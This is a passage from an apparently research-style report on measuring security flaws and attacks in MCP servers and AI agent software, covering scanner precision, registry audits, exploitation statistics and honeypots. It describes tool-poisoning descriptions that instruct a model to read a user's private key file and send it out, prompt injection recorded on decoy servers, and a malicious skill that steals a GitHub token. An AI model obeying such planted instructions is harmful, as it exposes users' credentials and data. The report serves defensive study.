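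### From alerts to real flaws

Most code scanners look for suspicious patterns without running the program. A rule for the image tool might flag any line that builds a system command from outside text. This would be a false alarm if earlier code already rejects dangerous names. Some newer scanners use a language model to read the code, but they raise false alarms too.

In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used an AI agent to search about 19,000 public MCP repositories for flaws. The agent reported 17,558, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. Oliveira and Fiser drew 2,287 of the remaining reports at random, had another model narrow them down to 438, and checked those by hand. Only 93 of the 438 were real flaws, or 4.1% of the random sample.

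If 4.1% of all 15,000 alerts are real flaws, there are about 610. Oliveira and Fiser get 770 because they multiply 4.1% by the number of repositories instead of the number of alerts. Both totals leave out any real flaws that the models missed or wrongly discarded.

A scanner's precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce the reported flaws in a sandbox. Semgrep, a widely used pattern-based scanner, had a precision of 19% (27 of 141 reports), and the team's own scanner had a precision of 83% (124 of 150).

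A scanner with high precision can still miss many flaws. A scanner from Tencent had a precision of only 37%, but it found 43 real flaws that the team's scanner missed.

Scanners that examine each tool separately also miss flaws that arise when an agent combines tools. In one example, a tool blocks dangerous commands, but an attacker can use a second tool on the same server to save a blocked command in a script, then use the first tool to run it. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such combinations on nine of the 100 servers.

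### The August 2026 census

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the entire official MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Code was available for 14,353 servers, or two thirds. A scanner read up to 40 files per repository, skipping tests and demonstrations, and searched for 31 patterns in eight classes of flaw. It flagged 2,183 of these servers (15.2%), including 1,599 (11.1%) with an alert in a class Kraishan rates as severe.

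Kraishan then labelled 414 cases by hand. These were 42 alerts from each of the seven classes that had any, plus 120 files without alerts. Of the 294 alerts, 165 (56%) were real, but precision varied greatly between classes. Kraishan therefore corrected each class separately:

$$\text{prevalence} = \text{observed share} \times \text{scanner precision}$$

| Class of flaw | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
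|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure: settings that leave a server open to the network | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency: the server doesn't fix which version of an outside package it installs | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch: the server opens any web address it receives | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection: outside text can run as a command | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
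| Ambient authority: the server gives itself overly broad access | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets: the code handles keys carelessly | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough: the server forwards a user's token to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning: a tool's description contains hidden instructions | 0% | – | – |

For command injection, 7 of the 42 labelled alerts were real, which lowers the estimate from 1.06% to 0.18%. For unauthenticated exposure, 30 of 42 were real, so the estimate falls only from 9.57% to 6.83%. A scanner can spot an unpinned dependency in a single line, but to confirm command injection it would have to trace where the text in the command came from and whether anything checked it before it ran.

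After correction, about 7.6% of servers have a severe flaw. Nearly all of these are cases of unauthenticated exposure, which Kraishan attributes largely to the default settings in common templates. (These are settings in code, and many of the servers may never run on a public network.)

The 7.6% is a conservative estimate because it is corrected for false alarms but not for missed flaws. Two of the 120 files without alerts contained a real flaw. Kraishan treats this 1.7% miss rate as small, but if these 120 files are typical, the scanner missed flaws in about 4,000 of the 248,817 files it scanned, compared with 4,719 alerts in total. This estimate rests on only two cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1,200 to 14,000 files.

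Both missed flaws were token passthrough, so the true rate of that class could be many times higher than 0.54%. The labels also come from one person, and nobody checked how often a second reader would agree.

Low precision hides changes in the number of real cases, which makes a scanner's count less useful as an indicator. The scanner flagged 152 servers for command injection, of which about 25 were real cases and 127 were false alarms. If the real cases doubled to 50 and the false alarms stayed the same, the count would rise by 16%, to 177. For unauthenticated exposure, the same doubling would raise the count by 71%. Applying the old precision of 17% to the new command injection count would give an estimate of 30 real cases instead of 50, so researchers would need to label a new sample each time they repeated the scan.

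### A much-discussed attack that the census did not find

Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's description. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) built a tool that adds two numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read the user's private key file first and pass along the contents as a "sidenote". When a description contained instructions to misuse the host's built-in tools, the attack worked in every trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

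Kraishan found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers and puts the upper limit at 0.027%, or about four servers. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. For 4,238 repositories, the same method gives an upper limit of 0.09%. Even so, obvious hidden instructions seem to be rare in the official registry.

The result is less informative about disguised instructions, which the four patterns for this class could miss. A remote server can also send agents a description that differs from the one in its public code. Li and Gao had even more success with instructions in a tool's error messages, which an attacker can produce only when the tool runs.

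*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports possible tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. That is only four servers, because the study used a different scanner, which worked on just 73. Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions on 18 servers, and most were demonstrations of the attack, so some of the four may be demonstrations too.

### Why scans disagree

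Vendors' headline figures can be much higher than those in academic studies. Enkrypt AI published *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025) while introducing its own MCP scanner. Semgrep's precision was 19% in the test by Zha and colleagues. If only that share of Enkrypt AI's flagged servers had a real flaw, the figure would fall from about 33% to about 6%.

| Study | What it scanned | Result |
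|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Public projects, with the general code scanner SonarQube | 7.2% with a flaw |
| Li and Gao | Listings on four marketplaces, with Semgrep | 833 servers with a flaw, about 2.7% |
| Enkrypt AI | 1,000 leading servers, with its own scanner | About 33% with a critical flaw |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories, with language models | About 610 real flaws, so at most 3.2% of repositories |
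| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry, with 31 patterns | 11.1% with a severe alert, 7.6% after correction |

The server counts in these studies can overstate how many servers were analyzed. Hasan and colleagues describe a study of 1,899 servers, but their 7.2% flaw rate is 42 out of about 580. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers but could extract tools from only about 31,000 listings, and some servers probably appear on more than one marketplace.

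The 7.2% in Hasan and colleagues is close to Kraishan's 7.6%, but it doesn't confirm that figure because the two studies mostly found different flaws. Half of the flawed servers in Hasan and colleagues had exposed credentials, whereas Kraishan's severe flaws were mostly open network settings. Oliveira and Fiser deliberately left out missing logins, so their result excludes most of what Kraishan counted.

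Researchers also differ in what they accept as a real flaw. Li and Gao found real flaws in 37 (90%) of the 41 flagged servers they checked, but Semgrep's precision was only 19% in the test by Zha and colleagues. Li and Gao first narrowed the alerts to code that tools use, then accepted a flaw if outside text reached a dangerous operation unchecked. Zha and colleagues accepted a flaw only if they could make the attack work. The results also depend on whether researchers score servers or alerts. A server with one real flaw and four false alarms counts as a success if they score servers, but as 20% precision if they score alerts.

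The programming language can also change the result. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately flawed servers. A code scanner caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't properly read JavaScript. Running the servers and watching what they did exposed all nine. If developers moved from Python to JavaScript, that scanner would find fewer flaws even if the code was no safer.

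OX Security's study doesn't belong in the table because it didn't examine the servers' code.

### What marketplaces check

Marketplaces could remove flawed or malicious servers before anyone installs them, but OX Security found no such vetting on the five registries it studied, according to The Hacker News. The official registry checks identity by tying each server's name to a GitHub account or a web domain (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). This makes impersonation harder but does not show whether the code is safe.

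Other marketplaces may not keep their links up to date. In mid-2025, Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links on four of them. In 212 cases the developer had deleted the GitHub account, so anyone could register the same account name and publish a different server at the old link. Another 304 listings had a similar weakness because the developer had renamed the account. Counting such listings repeatedly would take little effort and require much less judgement than a code scan.

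The share of servers a scanner flags is a poor measure of vetting. Li and Gao flagged 4.4% of servers on MCP.so and 1.2% on MCP Store, and suggest that MCP Store may vet its listings better. But MCP Store had the most listings with empty repositories or no instructions. Its servers may have fewer flaws because more of them contain little code.

### Servers that change after approval

Even careful vetting covers only the version checked. In a "rug pull", a server is harmless until people trust it and then becomes malicious. Kraishan looked for conditions that would allow this by comparing successive releases of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version. The description, software packages or web address had changed in 51.1% of them.

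In 40.6% of cases, at least one change was silent, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. For most of these servers, the description had changed, possibly only to correct a typo. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP doesn't notify users who have already installed such a server. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

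These percentages leave out servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had changed. Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days up to July 2026 and found that 25% of servers changed some part of their entry.

Frequent changes by a few servers can make the registry look less stable than it is. In Bharti's data, a median of 1.47% of entries changed per day. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

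$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

The measured share was only 11.9%, because the most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes.

Registry data also miss the most important changes, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A developer can give a tool new capabilities without updating the server's registry entry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had changed or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest versions of the servers it tracked.

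A tool's behaviour can change even when its server's version number doesn't. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the versions of 16 published servers and repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on them over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses. The sample is small, and a changed response isn't necessarily harmful.

### Do changes warn of flaws?

In Kraishan's data, servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a severe alert. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If 10% of servers without silent changes had a severe alert, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Servers with silent changes would then have odds of 0.33, which means about 25% of them would have a severe alert. That percentage is 2.5 times as high, while the odds are 2.96 times as high. The two ratios are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, but an odds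 ratio exaggerates the difference in probability when the outcome is common.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.56 to 3.42, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. Server age and size could explain part of it, because this comparison doesn't adjust for either. Older servers have had more time to change, and Kraishan found that older and larger servers have more severe alerts. Kraishan suspects that less disciplined developers both change their entries silently and write weaker code.

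The link also doesn't show that changes predict later flaws. Kraishan scanned the code as it stood in August 2026, after the changes, so a flaw could have been there since the first version. The outcome measured is an uncorrected scanner alert, which may be false and doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

Popularity is an even weaker guide. The correlation between a server's alerts and its GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, was 0.008, practically zero. After Kraishan adjusted for size, age and a few other traits, the odds of a severe alert were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for a similar server with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, and larger servers have more alerts, partly because they have more code for a pattern to match.

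Kraishan also divided the servers into ten equal groups by number of stars. Severe alerts were most common in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%. Popularity can't explain the differences between this group and its neighbours, because half of all the servers have no stars, so these groups must all have zero. Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest group are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers therefore can't be right.

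Bharti ranked servers by how often they changed in one period and tested whether the ranking predicted changes in a later period. The top 5% included 26% to 29% of the ranked servers that later changed, five to six times as many as a random 5% would include. About half of all the servers that changed had joined the registry too late to be ranked. The results show that past changes predict future changes, but not that they predict flaws or incidents.

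Bharti also checked whether servers changed their descriptions more often after an automated screen had flagged them. They changed them at 0.93 times the normal rate, which is not a detectable difference. This doesn't contradict Kraishan's result, because the data on flagged servers were limited and the screen judged descriptions rather than code.

Moves to a new host are probably the most useful of these changes to track, because each one could send users' data to a different owner. Kraishan counted 441 over roughly a year, or fewer than 40 a month on average. That is few enough for people to check in every case whether the original developer controls the new host. Researchers could then test whether servers that moved were later involved in incidents more often than servers of similar age and size that did not move.

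## Reported vulnerabilities and attacks observed in practice

To find out which flaws in published code lead to attacks, security companies track flaws from discovery to the first known attack and publish counts for most of the stages in between. The early counts give the most warning but consist mostly of flaws that never do any harm, while the late counts record real attacks but leave little time to prevent the next ones.

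### From discovery to attack

Suppose a researcher finds that an MCP server lets outsiders run commands. The researcher tells the developer privately and agrees to keep the flaw secret, often for 90 days. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE identifier, its number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Somebody may then publish exploit code, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Finally, an attacker may use the flaw on a real system.

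| Stage | What outsiders can count | Typical warning before attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Totals that the finders choose to publish | Longest, but often without the product's name |
| Reported | Advisories, once they become public | Shorter, because of the period of secrecy |
| Identified | CVE identifiers | A median of 80 days, among flaws that attackers went on to use |
| Exploit code published | Programs on GitHub and similar sites | Often less than two days |
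| Attacked | Catalogues of exploited flaws, attacks on decoy servers | None for the first victims |

Few findings get through all the stages. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in widely used software, had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026. Of these, 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Using a wider set of records, VulnCheck traced 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two of them. More findings will reach the later stages as secrecy periods end. Others will drop out. For example, the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received.

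The stages can also happen in a different order. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that attackers had used 23% of newly exploited flaws by the day the identifier appeared. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes one way this happens with open-source AI software. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can work out the flaw from the new code. They can sometimes do this before the flaw has an identifier, so identifiers give no warning of these attacks.

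Exploit code is a more specific sign than an identifier, but most flaws with exploit code have no known attacks either. VulnCheck tracked over 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. Attackers had used 422 of that year's flaws by the end of December, according to CyberScoop, so at most about 4% of the flaws with exploit code were known to have been attacked. Some flaws that attackers use also lack available exploit code. In January 2026, about a third of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit.

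AI-written text is making the count of exploits less reliable. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's reviewers used to accept about 51% of the supposed exploits on GitHub and now accept about 45%. The most common problem is projects that contain no exploit code, followed by AI-written code that looks real but doesn't work.

### Counting reported flaws

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that, by VulnCheck's count, the number of CVE identifiers published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. In its mid-year forecast, cited by Trend Micro (2026), the security association FIRST had projected only about 66,000 for the whole of 2026.

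Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted discovery. Direct evidence supports this for only a small part of the rise, because few reports state which tools the finder used. Garrity combined two lists and found 1,061 flaws whose discovery was explicitly credited to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing their backlogs and more projects publishing advisories through GitHub. More organisations can also now issue identifiers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock. A fall in the count would be just as hard to interpret, because dips often occur when people are on holiday or ill, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

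In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities grew more slowly than the number of disclosures. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new vulnerability identifiers grew by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new identifiers fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

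The ratio then stayed near 1.4% while disclosures rose sharply, which would mean that attacks rose sharply too. KIberblick gives 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. Subtracting the 495 from the first half leaves 868 in four and a half months, or about 190 a month, compared with 83 a month before. However, Zero Day Clock, which includes VulnCheck's catalogue, showed only 674 for the first eight months. If both counts are right, about half of the year's total came in roughly ten weeks. Either attackers became much more active in the autumn or the sources count differently. A July forecast of continued slow growth in attacks may have been far too low.

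The 1.4% divides all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the identifiers published in the same period, so it also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw. In 2025 the catalogue gained 884 flaws, equal to 1.8% of that year's identifiers. Only 422 of those flaws, equal to 0.9% of the identifiers, had been published that year. The 0.9% will rise, because attackers often start using a flaw years after its publication.

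Attackers had so far used a similar share of the flaws credited to AI, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of these flaws are also recent.

Counting only the most severe flaws gives a somewhat better indication of attacks than counting all flaws. In Zero Day Clock's data, attackers used 270 of every 10,000 critical flaws within 90 days of publication, compared with 92 of every 10,000 at the next severity level down. But 61% of the flaws they used were rated below critical, because there are so many more flaws with lower ratings.

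The raw count of published flaws has some value because publishing flaws can attract attackers. OpenEMR, a medical records system, received more than 100 vulnerability identifiers in November 2026. Researchers had examined the software closely, and it had presumably not become worse that month. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck put vulnerable copies online as decoys. Attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of their identifiers being assigned. The same could happen to a popular agent framework if researchers examined it as closely.

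### Adjusting for search effort

A single person can noticeably change the number of reported flaws in MCP servers. Padilla filed 68 advisories in about ten weeks. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo, with one batch due for release in October. The count of public advisories would jump that month, even though Padilla had found the flaws earlier.

Dividing by the amount of searching makes counts easier to compare:

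$$R = \frac{\text{newly confirmed flaws}}{\text{servers tested with a fixed set of tests}} = \frac{68}{414} \approx 0.164$$

This is about 16 flaws per 100 servers tested. The share of servers with a flaw could be lower than 16%, because one server can have several.

Suppose that a year later a larger team runs the same tests on 4,000 servers and confirms 500 flaws. The rate has fallen by about a quarter, to 12.5 flaws per 100 servers, so this set of servers is safer. The raw count alone would make it look much more dangerous, because the count is more than seven times as high.

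The adjustment works only if every server is tested equally thoroughly. Padilla's testing program has 34 modules, and adding ten more would find more flaws per server. The team would have to keep the old version for comparison and run new tests separately. However, a frozen set of tests would miss new kinds of flaws, so the rate could fall while attackers switched to exploiting those.

The choice of servers also affects the results, because Padilla left out confirmed servers that rejected the tests, went offline or gave unusable replies. One person made the final judgement on each flaw, so a second team might accept more or fewer flaws.

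### Catalogues of exploited flaws

A catalogue of exploited flaws lists vulnerabilities that somebody has seen attackers use. Several organisations keep one, including VulnCheck and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The totals depend heavily on what counts as exploitation:

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 141 from January to August 2026 |
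| Zero Day Clock | Flaws newly listed in any of several catalogues | 674 in the same eight months |
| The data behind an exploit prediction model | Flaws with any recorded exploitation activity | About 12,000 a month in early 2025 |

Google's figure comes from Greig (2026), in *Google*, and the monthly figure from Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*. The first two figures mostly count newly noticed exploitation, while the monthly figure includes old flaws that attackers try month after month.

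CISA's catalogue is well known but omits many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. None of the OpenEMR flaws were in CISA's catalogue in early December, despite more than 1,000 recorded attacks.

Catalogues also change after publication. CISA edits existing entries, and two European catalogues keep no public history, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*. A researcher who downloads a catalogue a year later may see information that nobody had at the time, which would make a forecast based on it look more accurate than it was.

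AI software made up a small share of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, with 28 of the 495 (5.7%). The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), names 18 AI products but doesn't break the 28 flaws down by product. Eight of the products clearly help people build, run or connect agents:

- Langflow, Flowise, Dify, PraisonAI and n8n, which people use to build agents or automated workflows
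- OpenClaw, an AI agent
- LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's software to AI models
- MCPJam Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers

If the list is complete and each product has at least one flaw, between 8 and 18 of the 28 flaws are in agent software. With counts this small, a rise from 10 to 15 in the next half-year could easily be due to chance.

CISA doesn't seem to publish a count of agent software flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and making one would require some judgement calls. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) applies that label to a LiteLLM flaw that CISA listed on 2 September. But Wiz describes another LiteLLM flaw, in a function for testing MCP servers, that CISA had listed in June. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026)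 reports that the September additions also included Starlette, a general web framework. A count based on product names would leave Starlette out, even though attackers can combine its flaw with the one from June to take over a LiteLLM gateway without logging in.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), maintained by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will use a published flaw in the next 30 days. Its inputs include past exploitation activity, the affected product, the flaw's publication date and whether exploit code is available, according to Cyberwarzone's *What is EPSS?*. The current version, released on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws.

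Each flaw gets a probability of exploitation and a percentile, which are easy to confuse. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw has a 90.5% chance of exploitation and is at the 95th percentile, meaning 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. Because attackers ignore most flaws, a flaw at a high percentile can still have a low probability.

The model's developers compare its ranking of flaws with what attackers later did. On data from May 2026, the new version scored 0.633, the previous one 0.514, and random guessing would score about 0.025, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. (The company sells services based on EPSS.)

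The figures fit average precision, though the announcement doesn't name the measure. Average precision is calculated from a ranked list of flaws. For each exploited flaw, an analyst finds the share of flaws from the top of the list through that one that were exploited, then averages those shares. Suppose a model ranks ten flaws and attackers exploit only the first and fourth. The shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the score is 0.75.

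A model can rank flaws well and still give inaccurate probabilities. If it halved every probability, the order of the flaws and its ranking score would stay the same. If the probabilities are accurate, attackers should exploit about 10% of the flaws given a 10% probability. Empirical Security reports that the probabilities are more accurate in the new version, but it gives no figures.

Accurate probabilities would give forecasters a simple indicator for agent software. Adding them up for all known flaws in a fixed list of agent products gives the expected number that attackers will use in the next 30 days:

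$$E = \sum_i p_i$$

If three flaws have a 60%, 10% and 2% probability of being exploited, the expected number of exploited flaws is 0.72, even if one group of attackers tends to use all three together. The sum would need recalculating whenever the model that estimates these probabilities changes. Otherwise, a new version of the model could be mistaken for a sudden change in risk.

EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE identifier, so it usually misses important agent risks such as servers whose owners forgot to require a login and instructions planted in web pages. The exploitation activity it predicts includes attempts that may do no harm, so *E* predicts attacks on agent software rather than agent-driven incidents.

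### What decoy servers record

For 90 days, the cloud security company Wiz ran honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do. They imitated LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise and other AI services. Attackers exploited both of the MCP-related LiteLLM flaws that CISA listed in 2026. They used the test function to install cryptocurrency-mining software and sent back a valid MCP reply so that the test appeared to succeed.

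Wiz also recorded what it interprets as prompt injection against agent frameworks. The attackers seem to have told each agent to contact a computer they controlled, which would show them that the agent had obeyed. Wiz inferred this from the commands that ran and did not capture the prompts. Other intruders looked for the keys that LiteLLM uses to access paid AI models. Some knew the software well enough to find a key stored only in memory.

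These results show that attackers have adapted to agent software. They can't be used to measure how fast attacks are growing, because Wiz gives no totals for decoys, attackers or attacks that a later study could compare with its own.

In 2025 the security company GreyNoise set up an open decoy MCP server, one that required a key, and one with a key left exposed on purpose. None of them recorded an attack specific to MCP, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a decoy that imitated exposed AI infrastructure in general and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days around the start of 2026. The sessions included a separate campaign to look for MCP servers.

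About 1,000 sources reached an open MCP decoy that ran from May to July 2026, according to OffSeq, a site that tracks threats. Of these, 596 communicated using MCP and 24 attacked the decoy. Nineteen of the 24 looked for credentials. Intruders later tried three stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models at the owner's expense.

Tool calls to this decoy rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. A few busy attackers could account for the increase, so it may not reflect an equally steep rise in danger. The 24 sources made more than 1,100 attempts to run commands, read files or look up secrets, an average of 47 each. The decoy had also been online longer by July, so more attackers may have known about it.

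Researchers could reduce both problems by starting identical new decoys every month and counting the distinct sources that attack each one in its first 30 days. They would also need to change the decoys' addresses, since attackers share lists of known decoys.

Decoys are much better at detecting indiscriminate attackers than targeted ones. An indiscriminate attacker scans thousands of addresses and tries the same attack on all of them, so some attempts reach a decoy. A targeted attacker chooses a particular company and might send its agent a malicious email or log in with an employee's stolen password. That attacker has no reason to contact an unrelated server, and may recognise a decoy if they encounter one.

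The same bias appears in data on ordinary software. Zero Day Clock reports that one large network of decoys had recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws catalogued as exploited. The share was 45% for network devices, which are usually reachable from the internet, but 2% for operating systems. Coding agents on people's laptops are more like operating systems in this respect, because attackers normally reach them through text or files that the agents open.

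Attacks on decoys can still resemble attacks on real systems. Microsoft (2026) describes intruders who took over a real LiteLLM gateway, most likely through its exposed interface. They may have used the flaw in the MCP test function. CISA listed that flaw in June, about two months before Microsoft published its account, but the break-in may have happened before the listing.

### Malicious packages and skills

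Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* reports that a group called TeamPCP added credential-stealing code to two releases of the LiteLLM gateway. The group had already compromised other developer tools, including the security scanner Trivy. A company that had fixed every known flaw in its gateway could still have exposed its credentials by installing one of these releases.

Malicious releases skip the early stages, such as advance reporting, that make ordinary flaws visible. The attack starts when people install the release, so catalogues and EPSS give little warning. Outsiders could instead track conditions that help malicious code spread. For example, Kraishan counted MCP servers that install outside packages without specifying an exact version.

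Once researchers find a malicious release, they can estimate its reach from download counts. Suppose a package has a million downloads a day, a malicious version stays available for three hours, and 40% of downloads during that time take the newest version. The malicious version would then be downloaded about 50,000 times. A hundred malicious packages that nobody uses would do far less damage, even though they would rank higher by number of packages.

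Repeated random samples would show how common malicious skills are better than the number a marketplace removes, which depends on how hard its staff look. Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills that exposed credentials in a random tenth of one marketplace, which implies about 830 in the whole marketplace. A second sample of the same size would have to contain about 110 such skills before researchers could be fairly confident that they had become more common.

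## Who holds the data and what outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can count servers, packages, leaked keys and reported flaws because much of this data is public. Private companies hold most of the records of what agents did and what damage followed, and they rarely publish them.

| Source | Who holds it | Who may use it | How often it changes | How far back it goes | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
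| Registries | The MCP project, Smithery and other marketplaces | Anyone | Continuously | September 2025 for the official registry | Companies' internal servers |
| Package indexes | npm, PyPI and others | Anyone | Daily | November 2024 for MCP | Whether an agent ever ran the package |
| Internet scans | Censys, Shodan, FOFA | Mostly subscribers | Continuously | 2025 for most MCP studies | Local servers, and tools behind a login |
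| Secret scanners | GitGuardian, GitHub | Outsiders see published totals | Yearly, for GitGuardian's main report | 2021 | Keys on private machines |
| Vulnerability catalogues | The CVE programme, CISA, VulnCheck | Anyone, though some data cost money | Daily | 1999 for CVE identifiers | Careless setup and most prompt injection |
| Honeypots | Wiz, GreyNoise and other security companies | Outsiders see occasional reports | Continuously, for the owner | 2025 for MCP decoys | Targeted attacks |
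| Incident databases | The AI Incident Database, the OECD, the Agent Incident Registry | Anyone | From daily to occasionally | 2022 for the agent registry | Harm that nobody made public |
| Agent platforms' logs | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and others | The platform and, in part, its customers | Continuously | Depends on how long each company keeps logs | Effects outside the platform |
| Cloud and identity providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | The customer concerned | Continuously | Depends on the customer's settings | Whether a person or an agent used a credential |
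| Insurers | Each insurer | That insurer | With each claim | Decades for similar risks, very little for agents | Losses without a claim |

### Local and internal servers

Surveys leave it unclear how common local MCP servers are. Glama (2025), which runs a platform for MCP servers, reports that consumers overwhelmingly prefer remote ones. DreamFactory's *35 MCP Server Statistics Every Enterprise Should Know in 2026*, a marketing page, says 86% of users choose local servers. The two companies may be describing different groups of users. DreamFactory's arithmetic is also unreliable, since the page gives growth from 3 servers to 6,878 as 2,200% when it is about 229,000%. The companies that make host applications could provide better data by counting local servers, if their software sends them usage data.

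Companies also build MCP servers for their own staff, usually without a public address. Uber has over 10,000 internal services and a system that turns them into MCP tools, and its agents run more than 60,000 times a week, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If each service became one server, Uber would have almost as many as the 12,520 that Censys could reach on the internet in April 2026. Agent use at companies like Uber could double without changing the results of a public scan.

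Some of these companies already measure what outsiders want to know. Amazon's internal registry checks agents' setups for the three abilities that together let an attacker steal data, so Amazon could count how many of its own agents have all three. Outsiders have to estimate that number from public skills.

### From a request to its effect

The most serious gap is in the logs that would connect a user's request to an agent's tool call and its result. For example, an AI support agent might read an email with a planted instruction and export the customer database. The agent platform may have a copy of the email and the model's reply. The database log records an export made with a valid credential, but if the agent borrowed an employee's credential, that log can't show whether the agent or the employee acted. An investigator has to join the platform's records with the database log, and the two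 may not share an identifier.

*What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes this problem at Datadog, which sells the monitoring product they used. Application logs could capture an agent's final action without the prompt or document that led to it. Datadog also found AI applications that contacted model providers directly instead of through the company's gateway, so an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed them.

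A log of the model's conversation can make a successful attack look like a failed one. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack from a malicious skill for Claude Code. The skill ran a command that sent the user's GitHub token to the attacker before the model received the skill's text. The model then refused to run the skill, so anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a successful defence.

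Model providers have good data on usage volume. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google all count the tokens (small pieces of text) that each request uses. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Monthly totals from a few companies would therefore greatly improve estimates of harm per use. Totals for tool calls would be even more useful, because an agent can use a million tokens reading reports without changing anything, or delete a database with one short command.

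Even complete logs would miss some incidents. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail silently, continuing with plausible but wrong results and giving no error message. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

Insurers see some of the losses that agents cause. But most of their exposure to agents comes from general policies that don't mention AI, so they may never learn from a claim that an agent was the cause. Lawsuits can also take years to resolve, and many end in private settlements.

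### What a shared record would contain

Companies could pool their logs more easily if they recorded the same things in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for recording what software does. It calls the record of one operation a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agent runs, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single steps such as tool calls. Companies can already use both, although OpenTelemetry still labels them as in development.

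Take an invented case in which a developer asks an agent to delete old test records and the agent deletes a live table:

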